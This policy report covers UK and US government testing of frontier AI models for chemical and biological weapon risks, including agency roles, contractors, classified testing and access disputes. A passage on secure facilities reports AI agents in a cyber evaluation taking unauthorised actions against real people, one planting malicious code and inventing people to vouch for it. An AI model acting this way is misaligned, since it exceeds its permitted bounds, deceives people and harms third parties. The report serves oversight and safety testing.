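The executive order had left open which agency would test for which danger. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) settled much of this on 24 October. Biden made the US institute the main point of contact with AI developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release. He assigned testing for nuclear risk to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

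| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | US institute | A roadmap by the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US institute; a pilot project at the Energy Department |
| Cyber | US institute | National Security Agency |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly NNSA | Energy Department, mainly NNSA |
| Autonomous behaviour | US institute | None specified |
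| Privacy, discrimination and other rights | US institute, "as appropriate" | None specified |

The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful autonomous behaviour. Within the same period, the institute had to issue guidance on measuring models' abilities in these areas, which the January draft would partly provide. Other agencies had to send it their test results within 30 days, and if any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was responsible for telling the developer. It also had to report to the president each year.

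Biden was much less definite about classified AI testing for chemical and biological threats than for cyber and nuclear ones. He gave the National Security Agency 120 days to develop cyber tests, and the Energy Department the same time to seek to build nuclear tests. For chemistry and biology, he asked for a plan within 210 days and a pilot project within 270. The Department of Homeland Security was to help judge whether proposed tests were feasible.

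Diplomacy may be part of the reason. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody "misconstrued" the evaluations "as offensive capability development". The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons but has renounced chemical and biological ones by treaty. A secret government project to test how well AI helps with a biological weapon could therefore look to outsiders like a treaty violation.

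Nuclear work also clearly belonged with NNSA, which already held the secrets, ran the laboratories and had the legal authority to do both. Expertise in biology and chemistry was spread across the departments of energy, defence, homeland security and health, none of which had as strong a claim. Biden did not explain why he chose the institute, but a civilian body that already dealt with AI companies was a reasonable place to bring this knowledge together. Responsibilities still overlapped somewhat, since the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* announced that the department would also coordinate chemical and biological assessments across the government. The TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that the institute chaired, was one attempt to manage this shared responsibility.

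### Doubts about money, staff and independence

These were large duties for a small organisation. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in the 2024 financial year. Britain's Taskforce had started with much more, £100 million, though that was not a single year's budget.

In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that it had shared too little about how it would choose the recipients, and said that findings in the field were often self-referential and had received little outside criticism. Their concern was partly about independence, since an institute that relied on a small circle of researchers might adopt that circle's views about which risks mattered. Britain's arrangement with Gryphon Scientific raised a related problem because the firm worked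 for both the developers and the government.

The institute also depended on companies' goodwill. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major new models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

Concern about who influenced the institute persisted, but shifted from a research community in 2023 to the president's staff by 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, describes the institute as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same story, reports that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

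### What survived the change of administration

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an order from the same month directing senior officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

The memorandum lasted longer, until Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026. For more than 16 months, its tasks formally remained in force under a president who had not set them. All the testing deadlines fell in that period. The roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests was due on 22 May 2025 and the pilot project on 21 July. The roadmap was to go to the national security adviser, not the public, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone completed it.

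The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about the AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use themselves. It provides for tests of whether such systems are reliable and secure, but not for tests of whether a commercial model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It does not mention the US institute, and Trump did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce. The White House justified the change with two complaints unrelated to weapons testing, that Biden's memorandum had imposed "ideological mandates" and that it had left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so secret chemical and biological tests may be continuing under its instructions.

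The institute's unclassified role has survived best. After it was renamed in June 2025, the institute was still the main point of contact for developers, and it still runs voluntary tests. NIST currently gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the institute should examine. The same three came first in Biden's list. Autonomous behaviour and civil rights, which came after them, are not among NIST's examples.

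Trump's executive order of June 2026 requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Neither of Trump's June directives publicly sets up an equivalent process for chemistry and biology.

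## The argument for testing chemistry and biology early

Neither government published a full argument for putting chemistry and biology among its first tests. British officials said that the risk was serious and plausible and that they had a partner who could test for it. American officials mostly wrote the subject into definitions and lists of tasks. But the reasons that officials and their supporters have given amount to an argument with five premises:

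1. **Severity.** A chemical or biological attack could kill a very large number of people.
2. **Plausibility.** AI models are gaining knowledge that would help someone carry out such an attack.
3. **State knowledge.** Only governments can test for this properly, because information about the threat is secret.
4. **Measurability.** Questions written by experts give clear scores.
5. **Agreement.** Almost nobody opposes preventing such attacks.

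A premise can support starting the tests early without supporting a larger budget for them than for anything else.

### Severity

The severity premise depends on multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one kind of attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 10 million people. Its expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. Another kind has a 1 in 10 chance and would kill 1,000 people, so its expected toll is 100 deaths a year. The first deserves far more attention, even though it probably won't happen in a reader's lifetime. But nobody knows the real probabilities. If the chance of the first attack were 1 in a million, its expected toll would fall to 10 deaths a year, and the second would deserve more attention.

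Only a pathogen that spreads from person to person could plausibly kill on the scale of the first example. It multiplies after release, so a small amount could start a pandemic. Covid-19 killed millions of people. A chemical does not reproduce, so the quantity released limits the harm. In 1995 a well-funded Japanese cult with trained chemists released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

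Many biological agents do not spread this way either. Anthrax, for example, does not normally pass between people. Letters containing it killed five Americans and made 17 ill in 2001, according to O'Brien's *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*. The severity premise therefore applies only to some biological agents, not to chemistry and biology as a whole.

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) want evaluators to give priority to any model that could substantially help with work capable of causing a new pandemic in people, an equivalent outbreak in animals or plants, or widespread environmental damage. They argue that there may be little chance of stopping such harm once it has begun. They include accidents as well as attacks, whereas the American guidance on misuse excluded accidental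 harm.

The institutes test chemistry and biology together, even though their worst cases are so different. The argument for separating them is that a joint test could miss what a model can do in chemistry, and it doesn't depend on chemicals being as deadly as a pandemic. If most of the test's designers are biologists, they may write mainly about pathogens and reduce chemistry to facts about named toxic substances. But knowing that a compound is toxic is very different from being able to plan its manufacture or work out why a reaction failed. And if a joint test has 90 questions on biology and 10 on chemistry, a model that goes from 2 to 8 correct answers in chemistry has improved greatly, but its total score rises by only 6 points in 100.

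Chemistry's worst case is much smaller than biology's, which is a good reason to spend less on testing it but not to hide its results in a joint score. The overlap between the two fields is a better argument for testing them together. Toxins and medicines belong to both, and both depend on laboratory skill that is hard to test in writing, so the same staff, facilities and methods can serve both. Institutes should probably share these but write separate tests and publish separate scores.

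Chemistry also needs its own argument about likelihood. A poisoning with a few victims would be a much smaller disaster than a pandemic, but more people might be able to carry it out. Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned on 5 December 2026 that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical, biological and autonomous weapons, as EconoTimes reported in *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons* (2026). Two months earlier, the head of the domestic service, MI5, had singled out biological weapons.

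### Plausibility

An attacker needs materials, equipment, time and tacit knowledge as well as information, and must also want to carry out an attack. The cult that attacked the Tokyo subway also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money and scientists. If the hard part of making a weapon is something a model cannot supply, a model that knows more biology may add very little to the risk.

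Two studies from early 2024 seemed to support the sceptics. RAND and OpenAI each asked people to play attackers and plan on paper, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Pannu and colleagues noted that neither study found that the model made a statistically significant difference to the plans. These results were less worrying than RAND's preliminary result, which Casagrande had described to the Senate in 2023.

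These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern models from mid-2023. The studies were also small. OpenAI's had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, so its comparison between experts had about 25 people in each group. Groups of that size can reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would put the average participant in one group above nearly four-fifths of the other.

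The experts who had GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on all five measures, though the gains were not statistically significant. If the model had made no difference and the measures were independent, this would happen by chance in about one in 32 studies. But the same people produced all the scores, so the measures were not independent, and the pattern is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

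More importantly, a planning exercise cannot test the objection about tacit knowledge, because nobody in it does any laboratory work. The two studies suggested that models in 2023 added little to what people could find online, but they could not show whether someone with a good plan would then fail in the laboratory. Later laboratory studies come closer to answering that question.

Better information from a model makes an attack more likely to succeed even when other barriers remain, though the sceptics are right that those barriers matter. Suppose an attacker must obtain information, master the laboratory work and acquire materials, and has a 10% chance of succeeding at each stage. The chance of completing all three is 1 in 1,000. If a model raises the first chance to 50%, the overall chance becomes 5 in 1,000. The attacker will still almost certainly fail, but success is five times more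 likely. The model would add nothing only if another stage were impossible for this attacker. The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent, but a model that can explain why an experiment went wrong may help with the laboratory work too.

Some of the other barriers are falling anyway. Pannu and colleagues point to automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, and to general-purpose models that have directed laboratory robots. The number of people with relevant training is probably also growing. In *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall* (2024), Biden's homeland security adviser counted more than 50 maximum-containment laboratories in over 20 countries, and said half of these laboratories had opened in the previous decade.

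Governments can directly restrict access to the materials needed for a weapon. British guidance from October 2024 recommends that sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. The guidance is voluntary, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), and the government says that making it mandatory remains an option. A critic could reasonably argue that a binding rule would do more good than more model tests, since it would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. Pannu and colleagues support mandatory screening but consider it insufficient, because once dangerous information is public, people can use it in places without such a rule.

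Official concern has grown since the British government's cautious papers of October 2023. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, MI5 director general Ken McCallum said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026). He said AI could "change the stakes" (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026), but that what he feared had not yet happened.

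The speech is good evidence of what worries the security service, but what worries it most may not be what is most likely to happen. McCallum also said that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. This shows that people planning violence do use AI, though not that they use it for biology.

Evidence from models and their users also supports early testing, but it is not conclusive. In December 2025 the UK institute reported that frontier models had passed its expert baseline on open-ended biology questions, but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that laboratories use routinely, from start to finish. It cautioned that results from controlled tests might not carry over to real work. The models it tested are now a year old. Anthropic later reported five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used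 its Claude models for biological work with potential weapons applications. As EconoTimes noted, the company did not claim that those users intended harm.

Developers also have little reason to stop making their models better at biology. A Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, 2026). If so, the dangerous ability will tend to grow along with the medical one, even if no one intends it. The plausibility premise was largely a forecast in 2023, and it has held up fairly well.

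### State knowledge

Gryphon's work for Anthropic was already an exception to Sunak's claim in 2023 that only governments could do this testing properly, and RAND and OpenAI soon ran their own studies. Pannu and colleagues based their priorities on decades of published debate about dangerous research. In 2024 they noted that neither the British nor the American government had released a standardised evaluation method, so outsiders then had little official work to build on.

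Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. An expert can write an ambiguous question or mark a correct answer wrong, and a test that seems difficult to its designers may be easy for a student. Outside scientists normally catch such problems by reading the questions. When a government publishes only a score, readers have to trust that someone inside has checked them.

A more defensible premise is that governments' intelligence about attackers can help in choosing a test, even if other bodies can also write good ones. If most plots fail in the laboratory, even a well-designed test of planning is of limited use. MI5 set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026 to combine security and technical expertise, drawing on the UK institute and other agencies. Such an arrangement could pass knowledge about attackers to the people who test models, which no company could do alone.

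Some secrecy about the questions is justified. If an institute published them, developers might train on them, deliberately or not, and scores would rise without a gain in ability. Some of the answers could also be dangerous. But an institute could still publish the number of questions, the experts' scores and the margin of error, or let outside scientists with security clearance check the rest.

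Even with its secrets, the British state depends on companies for the models. On 24 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced a non-profit in *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), with £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute model credits, access to their models, computing and technical support. The lab will work mainly on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, not on testing models for danger, so it probably needs fewer secrets. But the UK institute tests both companies' models. Although the lab will be independent, the government might find it harder to publish results that embarrass companies that help it with biology.

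### Measurability

Expert questions suited a new institute well because they take few resources to run and give comparable scores for every model. But an institute risks measuring what is easy to measure instead of what matters, and then treating having a score as a sign that the subject deserves its attention.

Pannu and colleagues made a similar criticism. Many early studies asked whether a model would help with "bioweapons planning", a question the group considered ambiguous and too narrow to capture all the harms that matter. The question also makes little sense for specialised biological models. The few published studies had tested for different risks and made different assumptions about the threat, so their results were hard to combine.

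Pannu and colleagues proposed starting with the harm instead. An evaluator would first identify the kinds of biological work that could cause a pandemic, then ask what makes that work difficult now, and finally test whether a model removes the difficulty. They took a list of barriers from a 2018 report by the US National Academies and matched each barrier with developments in AI that might lower it. This gives an institute a reason to test one ability before another, which a bank of general biology questions cannot do. They also wanted tests of several AI tools working together, such as a chatbot that operates a specialised biological model, because none of the early studies had covered this.

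Judging AI models by how much they change the likelihood of a pandemic has its own drawbacks. That change is much harder to measure than a test score, and people will disagree about which barriers matter most. A strict focus on pandemics would also give low priority to an attack on the scale of the anthrax letters and to nearly all chemical threats.

Easy tests can still be useful as a first filter, because an institute can reasonably put off an expensive laboratory study of a model that does badly on basic questions. But once frontier models score above the experts, as they did in the UK institute's results of December 2025, nearly all of them pass and the test no longer helps an institute decide which to study further. Ease of measurement was therefore a much better reason for choosing biology in 2023 than it is now, when most of what remains to be measured is uplift.

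Another reason to test early, even if the scores are imprecise, is that a developer cannot design protection against an ability it has not noticed. Bettelheim and Owens write in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026) that guardrails are hard to build "when you don't know how some AI systems will act". Pannu and colleagues want the tests done before release for this reason. As an example of what can happen otherwise, they cite an open model whose academic developers had left data on certain viruses out of its training as a precaution. Other scientists undid this within a few weeks of the model's release.

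### Agreement

Politicians of very different views agree that biological attacks are a serious danger. Sherwood-Randall worked for Biden, and Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Trump's first term, writes that the risk is "not just theoretical". In Britain a Conservative government began the tests and a Labour one has continued them. The agreement is also international, since the Biological Weapons Convention bars countries from making, stockpiling or using biological and toxin weapons. A United Nations working group on strengthening the convention is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

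This agreement helps to explain why officials chose the subject, but it is not evidence of danger. They might have chosen it for the same reason even if models had been useless at biology. Agreement can also protect a programme from scrutiny, because few politicians want to seem relaxed about biological weapons. People who agree about the danger may still disagree about what to do. O'Brien, for example, used the same article to attack the Biden administration for planning to cut investment in medical stockpiles.

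Political agreement has some practical value because tests are most informative when an institute repeats them over several years, and a subject with broad support is more likely to survive a change of government. Chemical and biological weapons have stayed on the American institute's list under both Biden and Trump, while civil rights have dropped off it. If two risks seem about equally serious, an official can sensibly start with the one whose funding is more likely to last, but this would be a poor reason to pass over a risk that seems much more serious.

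### Early testing, the largest share and the comparison with cyber

Early testing was worth doing in 2023, even if models were probably not yet dangerous, because the possible harm was very large, nobody knew how quickly models would improve, and a first set of questions cost little. An institute that waited would have had no earlier scores to compare with later ones, and it could not have recalled an open-weight model that turned out to be dangerous.

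An argument for giving biology the largest share of funding has to compare what the next pound would achieve there with what it would achieve in other subjects. The danger of a pandemic might justify spending the first £1 million on biology but not the tenth million, if the tenth would only buy more questions that every model can already answer. Of the five premises, only severity gives a direct reason to rank biology above other subjects, and it does so only for potential pandemics and only if plausibility is also reasonably strong.

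Cyber is the natural comparison, since both institutes chose it at the same time. A worst-case cyberattack would probably do less harm than a worst-case pandemic. A computer worm can copy itself from machine to machine much as a pathogen spreads between people, and an attack on hospitals or power supplies could kill, but deaths from a cyberattack are usually indirect, and engineers can often repair the damage.

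Cyber now has the stronger case on plausibility. Reuters reported McCallum's view that AI was "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a major advance in AI's ability to attack computer systems in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Cyber is also easier to measure, because a tester can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in, while biology tests have to use harmless substitutes.

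| Premise | Supports testing early? | Supports the largest share? | Does it hold for cyber? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes, most clearly for pathogens that spread | Yes for potential pandemics, but not for chemistry | Less strongly |
| Plausibility | Yes, since 2023 | Only together with severity | More strongly, because attacks already happen |
| State knowledge | Yes, for knowledge about attackers | No | About equally, though security firms also see many attacks |
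| Measurability | Yes in 2023, less so now | No | More strongly |
| Agreement | Only as a practical advantage | No | Partly, since many governments carry out cyberattacks themselves |

An institute's budget may not show which risks it considers most serious, because some tests cost more than others. Laboratory studies with human volunteers are much more expensive than automated tests on a practice network, so an institute that considered biological and cyber risks equally important might still spend more on biology.

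## Where the scientists, secure facilities and models come from

A chem-bio test requires scientists who understand the threat, a secure facility for handling sensitive questions and results, and access to the model. The British and American governments already had many of these scientists and facilities, though mostly outside the institutes. The models belong to companies, and neither institute can force a company to hand one over.

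### Threat expertise in Britain

The British government's main centre of expertise on chemical and biological weapons is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. Its site at Porton Down in Wiltshire dates from the First World War. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI.

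Kyle did not say whether Dstl's staff write test questions, judge answers, do laboratory work or advise on likely attackers. A test can draw on knowledge that no university or company has if weapons specialists write the questions, but if they only comment on a finished test, it may be much like one Gryphon could have written in 2023.

The institute also has its own specialists. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, describes a team that includes virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts, behavioural scientists and machine learning researchers. It lists no chemists, though the team's policy specialists cover both chemistry and biology. The list may be incomplete because the post was in biology, but the absence of chemists fits the worry that chemistry gets less attention in a joint programme.

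The new recruit was to study specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. Most offers would be between £65,000 and £145,000, and at the top grade nearly half the pay was a technical allowance. Recruits must also pass Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance that typically requires about ten years' residence in Britain, so even well-qualified scientists who moved there more recently would usually have to wait.

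The role of the UK Health Security Agency, which deals with outbreaks and chemical incidents, is much less clear. The agency appears in the advertisement only in a list of places where a strong candidate might have worked, and Kyle did not name it among the institute's partners.

Other departments decide how much help from a model is too much. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage CBRN risks and define thresholds for harm. An MP had asked whether the government had set a threshold of dangerous capability for AI models, and Narayan did not say that one existed. The MP also asked how the government could stop the release of a model that the institute considered dangerous. Narayan cited procurement rules and existing laws on chemical and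 biological incidents, but no power to block a release.

### The TRAINS Taskforce and the national laboratories

The US institute depended more on partners because NIST has no weapons programme. On 20 November 2024, four weeks after Biden's memorandum assigned the agencies their roles, the institute launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

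- the Department of Defense, with its AI office and the National Security Agency
- ten national laboratories and the Department of Energy, which owns them
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health, which fund and carry out medical research

Several of these bodies specialise in computing or cyber, so much of the knowledge about biological and chemical weapons would have to come from the laboratories or from other parts of the defence and homeland security departments. The US Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten laboratories as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so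 they have long experience of secret work.

Members agreed to lend expertise, equipment and other resources, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Pacific Northwest announced that its representatives would be Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who leads work on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja said they could help to determine whether models "could be used for harmful activities", but the announcement does not mention chemistry or biology. The two may well call on colleagues who know those subjects, but the announcement does not confirm that a chem-bio specialist from the laboratory has tested a model.

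By May 2026 the TRAINS taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, but NIST did not name the new ones. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a commentary from around that time, noted that the taskforce had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use. It also described the taskforce as new, though it was about 18 months old, which suggests that its work had attracted little public attention.

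### Contractors

The US institute also buys expertise. Signature Science (2025), a consultancy owned by the non-profit Southwest Research Institute, announced in October 2025 that the institute had selected it to develop benchmarks for the chemical and biological capabilities of frontier models. Their basic ordering agreement sets the terms for orders the institute may place later, up to a total of $3 million. The company did not say whether other firms could compete for the same money.

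The UK institute's 12-week contract with Gryphon in early 2024 cost about £392,000, or roughly $500,000. The American ceiling would cover about six contracts of that size.

Besides writing questions, Signature Science can run human uplift studies with novices in a laboratory, and its red teams pose as attackers who want to harm people, livestock or crops. The announcement covers specialised chemical and biological models as well as general-purpose ones, so the institute could use the firm to study the models that Johns Hopkins thought the 2025 guidance neglected. The work will take place at the firm's sites in Austin, Texas, and Charlottesville, Virginia.

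The company launched its AI safety service in 2023 and says its red teams work with developers. Those ties raise the same concern about independence that Gryphon raised in Britain, though the institute could reduce the risk by having national laboratory scientists review the questions.

### What classified testing allows and prevents

Testers can use secret intelligence about attackers and the findings of government weapons research in a classified test, but must leave them out of an unclassified one. For example, if an intelligence agency knows at which stage a particular group's project failed, testers with security clearance could give a model that problem and judge whether its advice would have solved it. Without the intelligence, they could measure only the model's general skill at that kind of work.

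A test question based on secret information is itself secret, so testers can't send it to a company's ordinary servers. They need the model to run on computers the government has approved for secret material. This requires much more cooperation from the developer than an ordinary customer account does.

On 5 May 2026 the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements "support testing in classified environments", and evaluators from across government may take part. NIST did not explain where the models would run, who would see the results or what would happen to copies of the models afterwards. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. NIST did not say how many were classified or how many concerned chemistry or biology, so the announcement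 does not confirm that any classified chem-bio testing has happened.

Secrecy prevents testers from publishing their methods and most of their results, so outside scientists cannot repeat the tests. Government scientists could repeat them instead. For example, one of the ten national laboratories in TRAINS could write a test and another could check it, though the founding announcement describes no such arrangement.

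Secrecy can also make a problem harder to fix, because an engineer without clearance might learn that a model gave a worrying answer but not what the answer was. In October 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might relate to national security, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

The institute also described its precautions for sensitive work that may not be formally classified. It divides staff into named groups and gives each group only the information it needs. Each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise has a code name. It also wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, so that they cannot train on the questions.

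Testers also need a wet lab for practical biology. The UK institute's advertisement mentions outside laboratories as possible partners, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute has tested one ability in a wet lab.

A secure facility must also prevent the model from acting outside it. During a cyber evaluation that the institute reported in August 2026, AI agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human rejected it, and investigators found no real-world harm.

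The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, with support from the NCSC, it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most evaluations. The incident did not involve biology, but a biology test that lets an agent search the web could fail in the same way and might leak sensitive questions.

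### What testers need from a developer

The UK institute wants access to both the version of a model the company plans to release and a "helpful only" version, which the company has trained to be useful but hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the release version can correctly answer 80 out of 100 biology questions but refuses half of the questions at random. It would score about 40. Testers who had only the release version could mistake its refusals for a lack of ability, and would then underestimate the danger if someone later got past its safeguards.

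The institute also asks to switch safety filters on and off and to give the model extra training. It wants regular technical discussions with the company's staff and the results of the company's own tests. Developers sometimes provide much of this. NIST says developers frequently give the US institute models with reduced or no safeguards. The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber filters off, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

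Testers need time as well. In 2024 the UK institute was aiming for three tiers of testing, with worrying results at one tier leading to the next:

| Tier | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or 1 to 2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tests that staff adapt to the model, with some work by experts | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full red-teaming by experts, and sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

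A model that raised concern at every tier would need about five weeks of testing, even if the first two tiers took one week each and the last took three. Uplift studies give the most direct evidence about biological misuse, but they are the slowest part and so the most likely to be compromised when a company allows little time. The institute was considering doing most of its testing on earlier, similar models, but did not yet know how similar they would have to be.

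### Voluntary access from 2023 to May 2026

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That June, Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. Parliament did not turn this promise into a legal duty.

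| Date | Country | Companies | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Britain | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Promise of early or priority access |
| August 2024 | United States | OpenAI, Anthropic | Agreements on research and testing, since renegotiated |
| December 2025 | Britain | Google DeepMind | Memorandum on joint research |
| May 2026 | Britain | Microsoft | Partnership on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience |
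| May 2026 | United States | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Agreements on testing before and after release, including in classified settings |

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Few details of individual tests were public at first. When Anthropic launched a new model and revealed that the UK institute had already tested it, MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called the disclosure "a rare move".

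Government testers seem to have gained deeper access over time, at least at Anthropic. Ticong reports that in September 2025 the company described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, and internal security information. The testers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. The best argument for access before release is that a company can still fix a weakness before the public has the model.

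The US institute kept its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic after the change of president, but MeriTalk reports that it renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST said the new terms followed directions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan, but did not say what had changed.

### The White House request of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

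The omission mattered for biology. As Ticong explains, Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers to the public. But Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos. British testers could presumably use Fable like any customer, but its safeguards would have hidden some of the abilities they most wanted to measure.

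The Cabinet Office responded that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the Commons about the withheld model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

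On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, "because they're American companies", and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model.

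Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but when it launched Mythos 5.1 it had said that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. A British official confirmed the request, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

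The official's claim about a consistent policy is hard to check. The UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. It had also tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected American organisations after a US government review. The claim could still be true if American testers had finished with both models first. The request would then have enforced an existing order of testing more strictly.

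The stated reason concerned computer security, but testers without the model cannot examine its biological capabilities either. Even a short wait could affect biological tests more than others. Trump's June 2026 order allows 30 days of government access. If British testers had to wait until that period ended, and the company released the model two weeks later, they could finish the automated tests before release but not an uplift study that takes several weeks.

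The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the UK institute before release. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute would keep its access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

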